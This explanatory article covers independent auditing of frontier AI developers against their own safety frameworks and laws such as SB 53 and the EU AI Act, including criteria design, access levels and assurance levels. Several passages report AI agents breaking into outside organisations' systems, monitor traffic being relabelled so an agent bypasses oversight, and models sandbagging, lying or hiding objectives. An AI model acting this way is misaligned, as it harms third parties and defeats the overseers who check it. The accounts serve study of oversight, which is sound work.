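# Independent verification of whether AI developers meet published standards

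## What is being checked, and by whom

Independent verification of AI developers means that someone outside a company checks whether it does what a published standard requires. The companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The standards deal mainly with severe harms: help in making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, theft of the models, and AI systems acting outside human control. The outside party, called the verifier, may be a nonprofit, a commercial auditor or a government agency.

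Independent checks are long established in other industries, where accountants examine companies' books and laboratories test electrical goods. AI companies began publishing safety standards only in 2023, and the means of checking compliance lag behind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in the paper's full sense, with deep access to non-public information and a view of the whole company, did not yet exist.

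### Four kinds of standard

The first of these standards was the developer's own safety framework, in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, at what threshold it will act, and what safeguards it will then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces these documents to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. Four more joined later, but only twelve had published a framework when METR counted.

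Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the more detailed standards, and its promises vary in strength. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report, its own account of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months, but describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". It makes further recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following unilaterally. The company can also rewrite the document. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 version makes delay depend on what competitors are doing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that such frameworks across the industry have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds,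 clear decision authority or genuinely independent audits.

A statute can turn such a document into a legal duty. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier obligations for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and review it at least once a year. A California State Assembly committee analysis called this a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Much of what a verifier would check under SB 53 is therefore text that the company wrote for itself, which gives developers an incentive to promise less so that they have fewer commitments to break.

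A regulatory code falls between a law and a company's own promises. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), and a Code of Practice describes how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission, most relevant providers have signed.

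Developers can also be checked against technical standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how an organisation manages its AI work. Both are voluntary, but laws can refer to such standards. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, according to Plural Policy's digest of the bill. Standards can also have gaps. When NIST drafted a standard for AI documentation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, objected that the draft covered models and datasets but not the full systems built from them, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level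 guidance*. A developer could meet such a standard without recording how the parts of a system behave together.

The four kinds overlap. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so the same sentence in a framework may be a public promise in one place and a legal obligation in another.

### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

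AI developers do most of the checking themselves. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

A customer or partner may also do the checking. A bank or a ministry can test a model before buying it, but few buyers have the skill to do this well. Brundage and colleagues give this as one reason for sharing the results of a single competent audit. Anthropic and OpenAI have assessed the safety of each other's systems. Both had the expertise, but each also had a commercial stake in how its rival looked.

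An independent third party should have no stake in the outcome. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers only whether the company took the steps it promised, not whether those steps improved safety.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, treats a verifier's independence as a matter of degree. It depends on who chooses the systems to examine, who decides what questions the verifier may ask, and who controls whether the findings are published. At the top of her scale, nobody restricts the scope of the inquiry or how the verifier describes the results. An outside firm still ranks well below that if the developer set the scope of its work.

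Bogen also complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and this confusion causes practical problems. Red-teaming, for example, means attacking a system to provoke bad behaviour. Discovering unforeseen harms this way requires a broad group of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while checking whether a particular safeguard holds requires specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that does the first and reports it as the second has not shown that the safeguard works.

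Testing measures what a model does. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But a test result alone does not show whether a company kept its promises, such as to run the test monthly or to hold back a model that failed.

An auditor compares evidence with stated criteria or claims and reports a conclusion. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of the four grades they propose. METR published another such review, for Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

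Certification gives a product or organisation a certificate or mark for meeting a fixed standard. Underwriters Laboratories has long certified consumer products, and manufacturers pay for the service because buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. AI companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but this covers their management systems, not the safety of a given model.

Government inspection rests on legal power. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for advanced models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission was demanding details on cybersecurity, safety and copyright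 from leading developers. A developer can turn away a private evaluator, but if it ignores the AI Office, it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or a request to withdraw the model.

### Why publication does not settle compliance

When a developer publishes a framework and later a report stating that it followed the framework, an outsider can confirm that both documents exist and agree with each other. It is harder for the outsider to confirm that they match what happened inside the company.

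Much of the evidence is confidential, often for good reason. Anthropic reserves the right to redact its Risk Reports to comply with the law, to protect intellectual property and privacy, and to keep dangerous details from people who would use them. A full account of how a safeguard works, for example, can help someone defeat it. Anthropic promises a full external review when a report both covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". But the company decides whether a model counts as highly capable, and its officers, its board or the trust that helps oversee it decide whether the redactions are significant. Brundage and colleagues expect confidential evidence to matter more over time, partly because developers may use some of their most dangerous systems only internally, where the public can't test them.

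Interpreting the evidence also takes expertise. A developer might report that its model scored below the danger threshold on a biology test. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives an example of what a reviewer should then ask: does a test of knowledge about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon, or only general microbiology? Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor given a million documents gets no further than one given none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

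The developer being judged also holds the evidence. It chooses which tests to describe and how to word a bad result, while its competitors are shipping products. Even without dishonesty, pressure to meet a launch date is enough to narrow what a safety team examines. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where a regulator deferred too much to Boeing's certification of its own aircraft and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

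Employees can reveal breaches of a company's published standards. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its staff and lets them report suspected breaches anonymously. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel that the EU has opened for whistleblowers at AI companies. These channels are worth having, but they depend on an insider noticing a breach and choosing to report it. If no one reports anything, that could mean all is well or that nobody looked.

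The EU's AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in the summer of 2026, including a break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The office sent the requests because it found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

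Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee an effective check either. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### Private verifiers, government verifiers, or both

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, commercial and nonprofit, to do most of the auditing. Their main reason is that the technology changes quickly, the expertise is scarce, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people who have it. They also argue that governments will already regulate AI and use it for national security, so giving them the audits as well would concentrate oversight, and therefore power, in one place. Many of the co-authors work at organisations that evaluate AI companies,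 including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The testing by the British and American institutes, which the paper cites, also suggests that a government can build technical skill when it tries.

The first argument for government verifiers is that they can compel developers to cooperate, whereas private evaluators depend on a developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with developers only informally before 2 August 2026 and could compel them afterwards. Private auditing also has a poor record where the auditor depends on a few large clients for its income, as the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed. But government verifiers also need expertise, which legal power does not give them. The European Commission has recruited a panel of 60 independent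 experts to support enforcement, and it concedes that the wider system depends on member states giving their own authorities enough resources.

Most serious proposals, including Brundage and colleagues', combine private and public roles. Private auditors would examine developers, while governments would set minimum requirements for the auditors' competence and independence, supervise them and punish negligent work. Financial auditing already works roughly this way. Another American idea is a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the hardest details of this idea are still unsettled, including who would pay and whether developers could refuse the body access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* cites drug regulation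 as proof that companies should not judge their own risks, but that system is also mixed, because drug companies conduct their own clinical trials under rules that a public agency enforces. The comparison therefore supports outside rules more clearly than it supports outside testers.

Developers hold, in the Frontier Model Forum's words, that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. Internal teams know their systems best. Outsiders can confirm the company's work by repeating or reviewing it, test the same claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and labour that the company lacks. Only the first two are checks; the third is closer to contracting. The Forum's report does not cover regulatory compliance.

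Brundage and colleagues agree with the Forum that auditing complements internal work, but they want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and widen the inquiry when something looks wrong. In the Forum's account, developers decide when an outside assessment would be useful and how deep it should go. A developer can accept that auditing complements internal work and still keep the verifier from seeing evidence that would count against the developer.

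Until the end of 2025 participation was voluntary, and most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Both began to change in 2026. By March a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In July Illinois enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California's SB 813 provided for the state to designate expert auditors, and by August Whitford (2026) was reporting a wider debate over similar plans from state and federal lawmakers. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. By the end of November Anthropic had admitted METR staff on such terms, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors.

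## Turning a published standard into criteria that can be checked

An auditor with full access to a company still has to know what would count as a breach. Companies write safety frameworks as statements of policy and rarely specify exactly what they will do, by when, and how it will be measured. The auditor therefore has to turn each statement into a criterion that can be checked against evidence.

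### From a sentence to a finding

The auditor first identifies the claim, which is what the company says it has done or will do. The auditor then restates the claim as a criterion, a statement precise enough for evidence to show whether the company met it, decides what evidence is needed, and tests that evidence against the criterion. Any case that departs from the criterion is an exception. The conclusion is the auditor's judgement of what the exceptions, if any, amount to.

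A simple example is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models at three-month intervals. That promise can serve as a criterion almost word for word, and it can be checked by calculating the time between dated test records. Anthropic found an exception, because its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and concluded that the risk was minimal.

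Most commitments need more translation than that before they can be checked. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to assess them. In the first, a reviewer grades the commitment as written, for example as a pass or a fail. This takes little effort, but two reviewers may interpret the same wording differently.

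Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires can break the commitment down into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In the paper's mock example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) accurate after a model's release. The five controls include two named staff who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls.

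The last method grades how mature a process is on a five-level scale, often with the third level as the target. If a company promises to forecast when its models will become dangerous, level one means it makes few or no forecasts. At level three, staff make forecasts consistently and managers use them in decisions.

Controls are the easiest of these to check, but a company could hold every meeting they require and still have a safety case that is wrong. The company also usually writes the controls or pays for them to be written, which gives it a second opportunity to make the requirements easy to meet.

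### A commitment worked through

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises several protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. One is "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Classifier guards are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous ones. Constitutional Classifiers is Anthropic's name for its system of such guards.

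The claim to check is that the guards running today are at least as robust as the first version. In the same passage, Anthropic also promises bug bounties, security controls and access rules for trusted users whom it exempts from the guards. The audit needs a separate line for each of these promises.

The sentence gives no measure of robustness. Robustness could mean the share of attacks that the guards block, or the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the guards), and a new guard might do better on one measure and worse on the other. The choice of attacks matters too. Attackers learn, so if the auditor compares today's results with the original ones, a better guard could look weaker because it faced cleverer attackers. A fairer criterion would be that the current guards let through no larger a share of a set of attacks, fixed in advance, than the initial guards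 do. Evidence could settle whether the guards meet that criterion, but the auditor wrote it, and Anthropic could reasonably answer that it had meant something else.

The auditor needs working copies of both versions and records of which guards ran on which products and when. If nobody kept the initial version, the comparison may be impossible.

The auditor runs the same attacks against both versions, then checks a random sample of days from the review period to see whether the safeguards were switched on.

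Checkable criteria need to define what counts as an exception. Suppose new guards block more attacks overall but let more through in one language, or one product runs without guards for an afternoon. The phrase "at least as robust" does not settle whether either is a breach. Anthropic adds that "specifics may change" as long as the measures remain equally or more robust, but the auditor still has no measure of robustness to check this against.

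The auditor can conclude that Anthropic met the criterion, that it did not, or that the wording does not allow an answer. Homewood and colleagues accept the third conclusion as legitimate. The test in Illinois's new audit law is whether a developer "substantially complied", which leaves room for minor exceptions. The auditor should print the criterion beside any verdict so that readers can see who supplied the definition.

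Even an audit that found no violations would leave out the claim that matters most to the public. Anthropic recommends that every developer present a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It "expects" to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. An auditor can check whether the company presented the argument, but if the argument failed, the company would not clearly have broken a promise.

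Another of Anthropic's plans is even harder to turn into a criterion. At a higher capability threshold, the company intends its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than "the collective abilities of the participants" in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Nobody can observe collective abilities directly. An auditor could count the jailbreaks each group found, but the outsiders' count depends on how much Anthropic pays them, so a smaller bounty would make the criterion easier to meet.

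### Six choices in designing a review

Homewood and colleagues set out six questions that a company must answer before such a review begins, and suggest three levels of ambition for each.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with subject experts |
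| What information can the reviewer use? | Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Structural sources, procedural sources such as internal reports, and staff interviews | All of these, plus operational and technical sources such as walkthroughs and system logs |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a light set of controls | Against a comprehensive set of controls |
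| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public, a summary to key stakeholders | A summary to the public, detailed results to key stakeholders |
| How do failures affect development and release? | They delay nothing | They delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | They delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
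| When does the review happen? | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The firms are paired because few reviewers can do the whole job. The paper rates the Big Four high on compliance experience and low on AI expertise, and rates evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise and low on compliance experience. These ratings date from May 2025, before METR gained some practice by reviewing Anthropic's sabotage reports.

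The minimalist column describes a review that would tell outsiders almost nothing. An accounting firm with little knowledge of AI would read board minutes and grade the framework's sentences as written. The company would then announce that a review had taken place, and could do so even if it had failed. The options useful to outsiders start in the middle column, where the reviewer has defined controls and the public learns the result. The paper addresses companies deciding whether to volunteer, which may be why it includes such an undemanding option.

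### Scoring the frameworks themselves

Someone without inside access can still assess how much a company's framework commits it to. A study first released in December 2025 did this for twelve companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

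A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scored 0% if it said nothing about the criterion, 25% if it gave limited detail, and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored each section, and two others then checked the scores for consistency.

Anthropic's score shows how the weights work. Under auditing, it received 25% for internal audit and 75% for its promise of outside compliance reviews. The two count equally, which gives 50%. Auditing is one of six parts of the governance group, along with decision-making (44%), advice and challenge (39%), oversight (50%), culture (63%) and transparency (72%). With the study's weights, the governance score is:

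(0.25 × 44) + (0.20 × 39) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.10 × 63) + (0.05 × 72) = 48.7

The first three terms are, in the same order, decision-making, advice and auditing. The study rounds the total to 49%. Anthropic's other three groups scored 26%, 21% and 41%, and the average of all four is 34%.

That was the highest score, followed by OpenAI's 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have reached 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting what their peers already promise. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Anthropic's promise about classifier guards, which lacks such a measure, is therefore typical of the industry.

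Only about 9 of the rubric's 100 points come from the seven criteria that directly reward outside validation, vetting, replication or auditing, or a promise not to interfere with outsiders' findings. The twelve companies earned an average of 1.5 of these points, and the points they missed here make up a little under a tenth of all the points they lost. All twelve scored zero on the promise not to interfere. Under the rubric, strong outside verification of security or misuse safeguards can also replace the company's own account of them, but no company's outside checks scored high enough for this to help.

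The totals warrant some caution because the boundary between 25% and 50% is a matter of judgement, and because the researchers disclose that their organisation helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework. G42 came third and had the highest mark for external auditing.

The scores are also out of date. The researchers revised their text after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but they still graded version 2.2, from May 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued five more versions. The research group's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on research papers and other documents as well as frameworks, so comparing the two sets of scores wouldn't separate changes in the companies from the change in method.

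The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is a more recent and broader scorecard. It gave Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, none better than a C+. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), these grades cover governance, documented harms and other matters as well as frameworks, and do not certify how safely any model performs.

### Having a standard, following it, and having a good one

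Readers can easily mistake a framework's score for a finding of compliance. Anyone can check whether a developer has a standard by looking for the document. Mistral, for example, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework when the researchers scored the frameworks.

To judge whether a developer follows its standard, a verifier has to look at what the developer does. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Outsiders could see the breach because the commitment was to publish something.

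Homewood and colleagues use the term "adequacy" for whether the standard is good enough, and they leave it out of compliance reviews. A developer might define a danger threshold for biology, test every model against it on schedule and pass an audit without exceptions, even though the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. Conversely, a company whose framework commits it to little may have careful staff who do far more than the framework requires.

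The December 2025 scores don't measure adequacy either, because a company can earn points for having a threshold or promising an audit even if the threshold is badly placed or the auditor is unqualified. To judge adequacy, a verifier needs a view on how much risk is acceptable, which audit skill doesn't provide. Anthropic argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until someone does, saying that a developer "complies with its safety framework" means only that the developer kept the promises it chose to make.

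### The incentive to promise vaguely

SB 53 gives companies an incentive to promise less, and so does any audit that holds a company to its own words. Anthropic's three-day delay shows how this can work. Anthropic had promised to test every three months, so it could tell that it had missed the deadline. A company that had promised to test "regularly" would have had no breach to report. Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval to six months because, it said, extra time produced better tests, which may well be right.

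Other companies have also loosened their wording. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders attack its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced an example that partly defined one threshold, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with a reference to "historical rates".

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. It argued that without a required level of assurance, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

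These cases do not show that verification caused the vagueness. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind had made a firm commitment to outside compliance reviews, so competition or fear of legal liability is at least as likely to be the cause. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, and its headline linked this to a lack of outside policing.

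Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews of very vague commitments could become box-ticking exercises. They suggest that companies replace optional clauses with conditional ones. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its assessments. The policy could instead have named the conditions under which the company must do so. They also suggest requiring reviewers to list every commitment that needs a sharper definition. This would take little effort and do a lot of good, because vague wording would then count against the company in the report.

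Graders can also penalise vague wording, as they did in the December 2025 study, and regulators can set minimum requirements. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, specifies what a signatory's framework must contain.

A standard may have good reason to leave some measures open. Anthropic's first policy called for tests with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not confidently make such predictions. An auditor enforcing the original wording would have demanded a number that nobody knew how to produce. But a company can leave the measure open and still follow a precise procedure, by recording before each round of tests which measure it will use, who chose it and why.

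The objection is strongest against a review that publishes only the word "compliant". It is much weaker when the report identifies the promises that were too vague to test and a separate body judges whether the standard is adequate.

### When the standard changes before the check

A developer can also avoid a breach by amending its standard before the audit. An auditor can guard against this by judging each action by the version in force when it was taken. This takes some work, because an auditor reviewing the year to August 2026 would have to apply six versions of Anthropic's policy.

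A small edit to a standard can change whether an auditor finds a breach. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard for more dangerous models. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. If a skilled employee could steal a model, an auditor might have found a breach under the old text but not under the new one.

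Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the danger thresholds, or if the company had put the required stronger safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. An auditor could check that rule, except for what counted as "sufficiently far". Under the 2026 rewrite, release decisions rely more on published arguments about overall risk, which makes it harder to check whether the company has met the standard.

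Some amendments make an auditor's job easier. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI-accelerated research referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Later that month it gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic also publishes its old versions and explains its changes, so outsiders can check what it had promised on a given date. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear reasons for the 2025 changes described above.

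What a standard permits can change even if its text doesn't. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider how much risk their models add compared with their competitors' models. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A release that would break OpenAI's framework could therefore become open to consideration after a rival releases a similar model. To check such a clause, an auditor needs evidence about the rival's model and safeguards, much of which the rival keeps confidential.

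A company may also have more than one standard in force. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also kept its Preparedness Framework, which covers internal practices that go beyond what the law requires as well. An auditor has to state which document each criterion comes from, because OpenAI could meet its legal duties and still break a voluntary promise.

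Auditors can also examine amendments to a standard. METR lists plans for updating the framework among the elements that safety frameworks share, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a chapter on how the company updates and approves the document. An auditor can check whether the right people approved a change, whether they recorded a reason, and whether the change took effect before or after the conduct it would excuse.

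## What the verifier can see, and how much confidence that supports

An auditor can apply a criterion only to evidence that the developer lets them see. For example, to check who approved a model's release, the auditor needs the approval record, because testing the model would not reveal this.

### What each kind of access can show

Black-box access lets a verifier send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer does. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call it the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves. A verifier who gets a model to write working attack code has shown that the model can do it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because a better prompt might have worked. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous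 AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need deeper access.

Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, which might include its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). These help a verifier investigate whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

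White-box access covers a model's architecture, all its activations and its weights, which are the numbers learned in training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Even full access to a model reveals little about how its developer behaves. For that a verifier needs other sources:

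- Documents show what the company decided and wrote down.
- Logs show what its systems recorded, so a verifier can compare them with the documents and find a policy that nobody followed.
- Compute records account for the use of the company's chips and can point to a training run that nobody mentioned.
- Staff interviews can bring out unwritten practices and gaps that employees already know about.

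Systems, staff and documents can all mislead an evaluator. Staff may write a document with the auditor in mind, logs omit whatever nobody recorded, and employees may move a sensitive discussion elsewhere when an evaluator is in the room. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that evaluators use all three sources and check each against the others.

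### When deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an audit gains from deeper access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model each probe could see, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. Where two combinations gave equally good audits, an auditor could in principle trade one resource for another.

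In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes. The gap is a property of the outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

The second task was to detect cheating by a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. Detection scores run from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). Probes with access to only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of how many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction and to the model's internal layers raised the average detection score by about 0.19.

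The third task was to detect lies told by four language models. A probe with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers (0.90). Adding more layers barely improved the score. The best-equipped probes' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, and for one kind of lie deeper access made the results worse.

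The first two tasks used tiny models, and the researchers, unlike a real auditor, knew the right answers in advance. But the results suggest that a verifier should ask for the access that suits the question. A verifier who suspects the developer of faking results has the strongest case for seeing inside the model.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about what they examined and still mislead people about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms.

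Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible system. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. An audit of Anthropic's public models during those weeks could have been fully accurate and still missed Mythos Preview.

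Configuration drift occurs when the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. A developer can change a model's filters, tools or instructions without changing the model, and providers have switched evaluators to weaker models at busy times without telling them. A similar error occurs when people are wrong about a setup from the start. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic misconfigured machines for cybersecurity tests, which gave models it meant to isolate live internet access, and the models broke into the systems of three organisations. An auditor who had tested those models in a properly sealed environment would not have learned of that danger.

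A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, it found that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitor. An auditor could have confirmed that the monitor caught every bad action in the traffic it covered and still have missed this gap.

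The last form, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public product well but its research systems badly. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards that an auditor tested on the public version.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far an audit has ruled out such errors. A level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. The readiness column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

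| Level | Duration | Access (each level adds to the one before) | Methods | Readiness | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with chains of thought and with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; signed company statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Achievable now | Most company statements; that practice matches the documents; that there are no undisclosed systems |
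| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; compute records; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the tested model is the deployed one; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 | That the samples are representative; that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
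| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment | That the monitoring works; that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspection of sites | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware; attacks on the verification tools themselves | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

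The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. Financial auditors, with far more practice, also have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. From AAL-3 upwards, auditors must satisfy themselves that nobody has left out anything important, so they need wide access.

Higher levels also cost more. The paper roughly estimates $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the levels above AAL-2. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though it acknowledges that an AAL-1 review would not count as an audit in some other fields.

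### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use a model internally before the model's safety review ends. The auditor must first define "use" to exclude testing, since reviewers have to run a model to test it, and decide whether a lightly retrained version counts as a new model. For each model, the auditor then compares the date the review ended with the date staff first used the model for other work.

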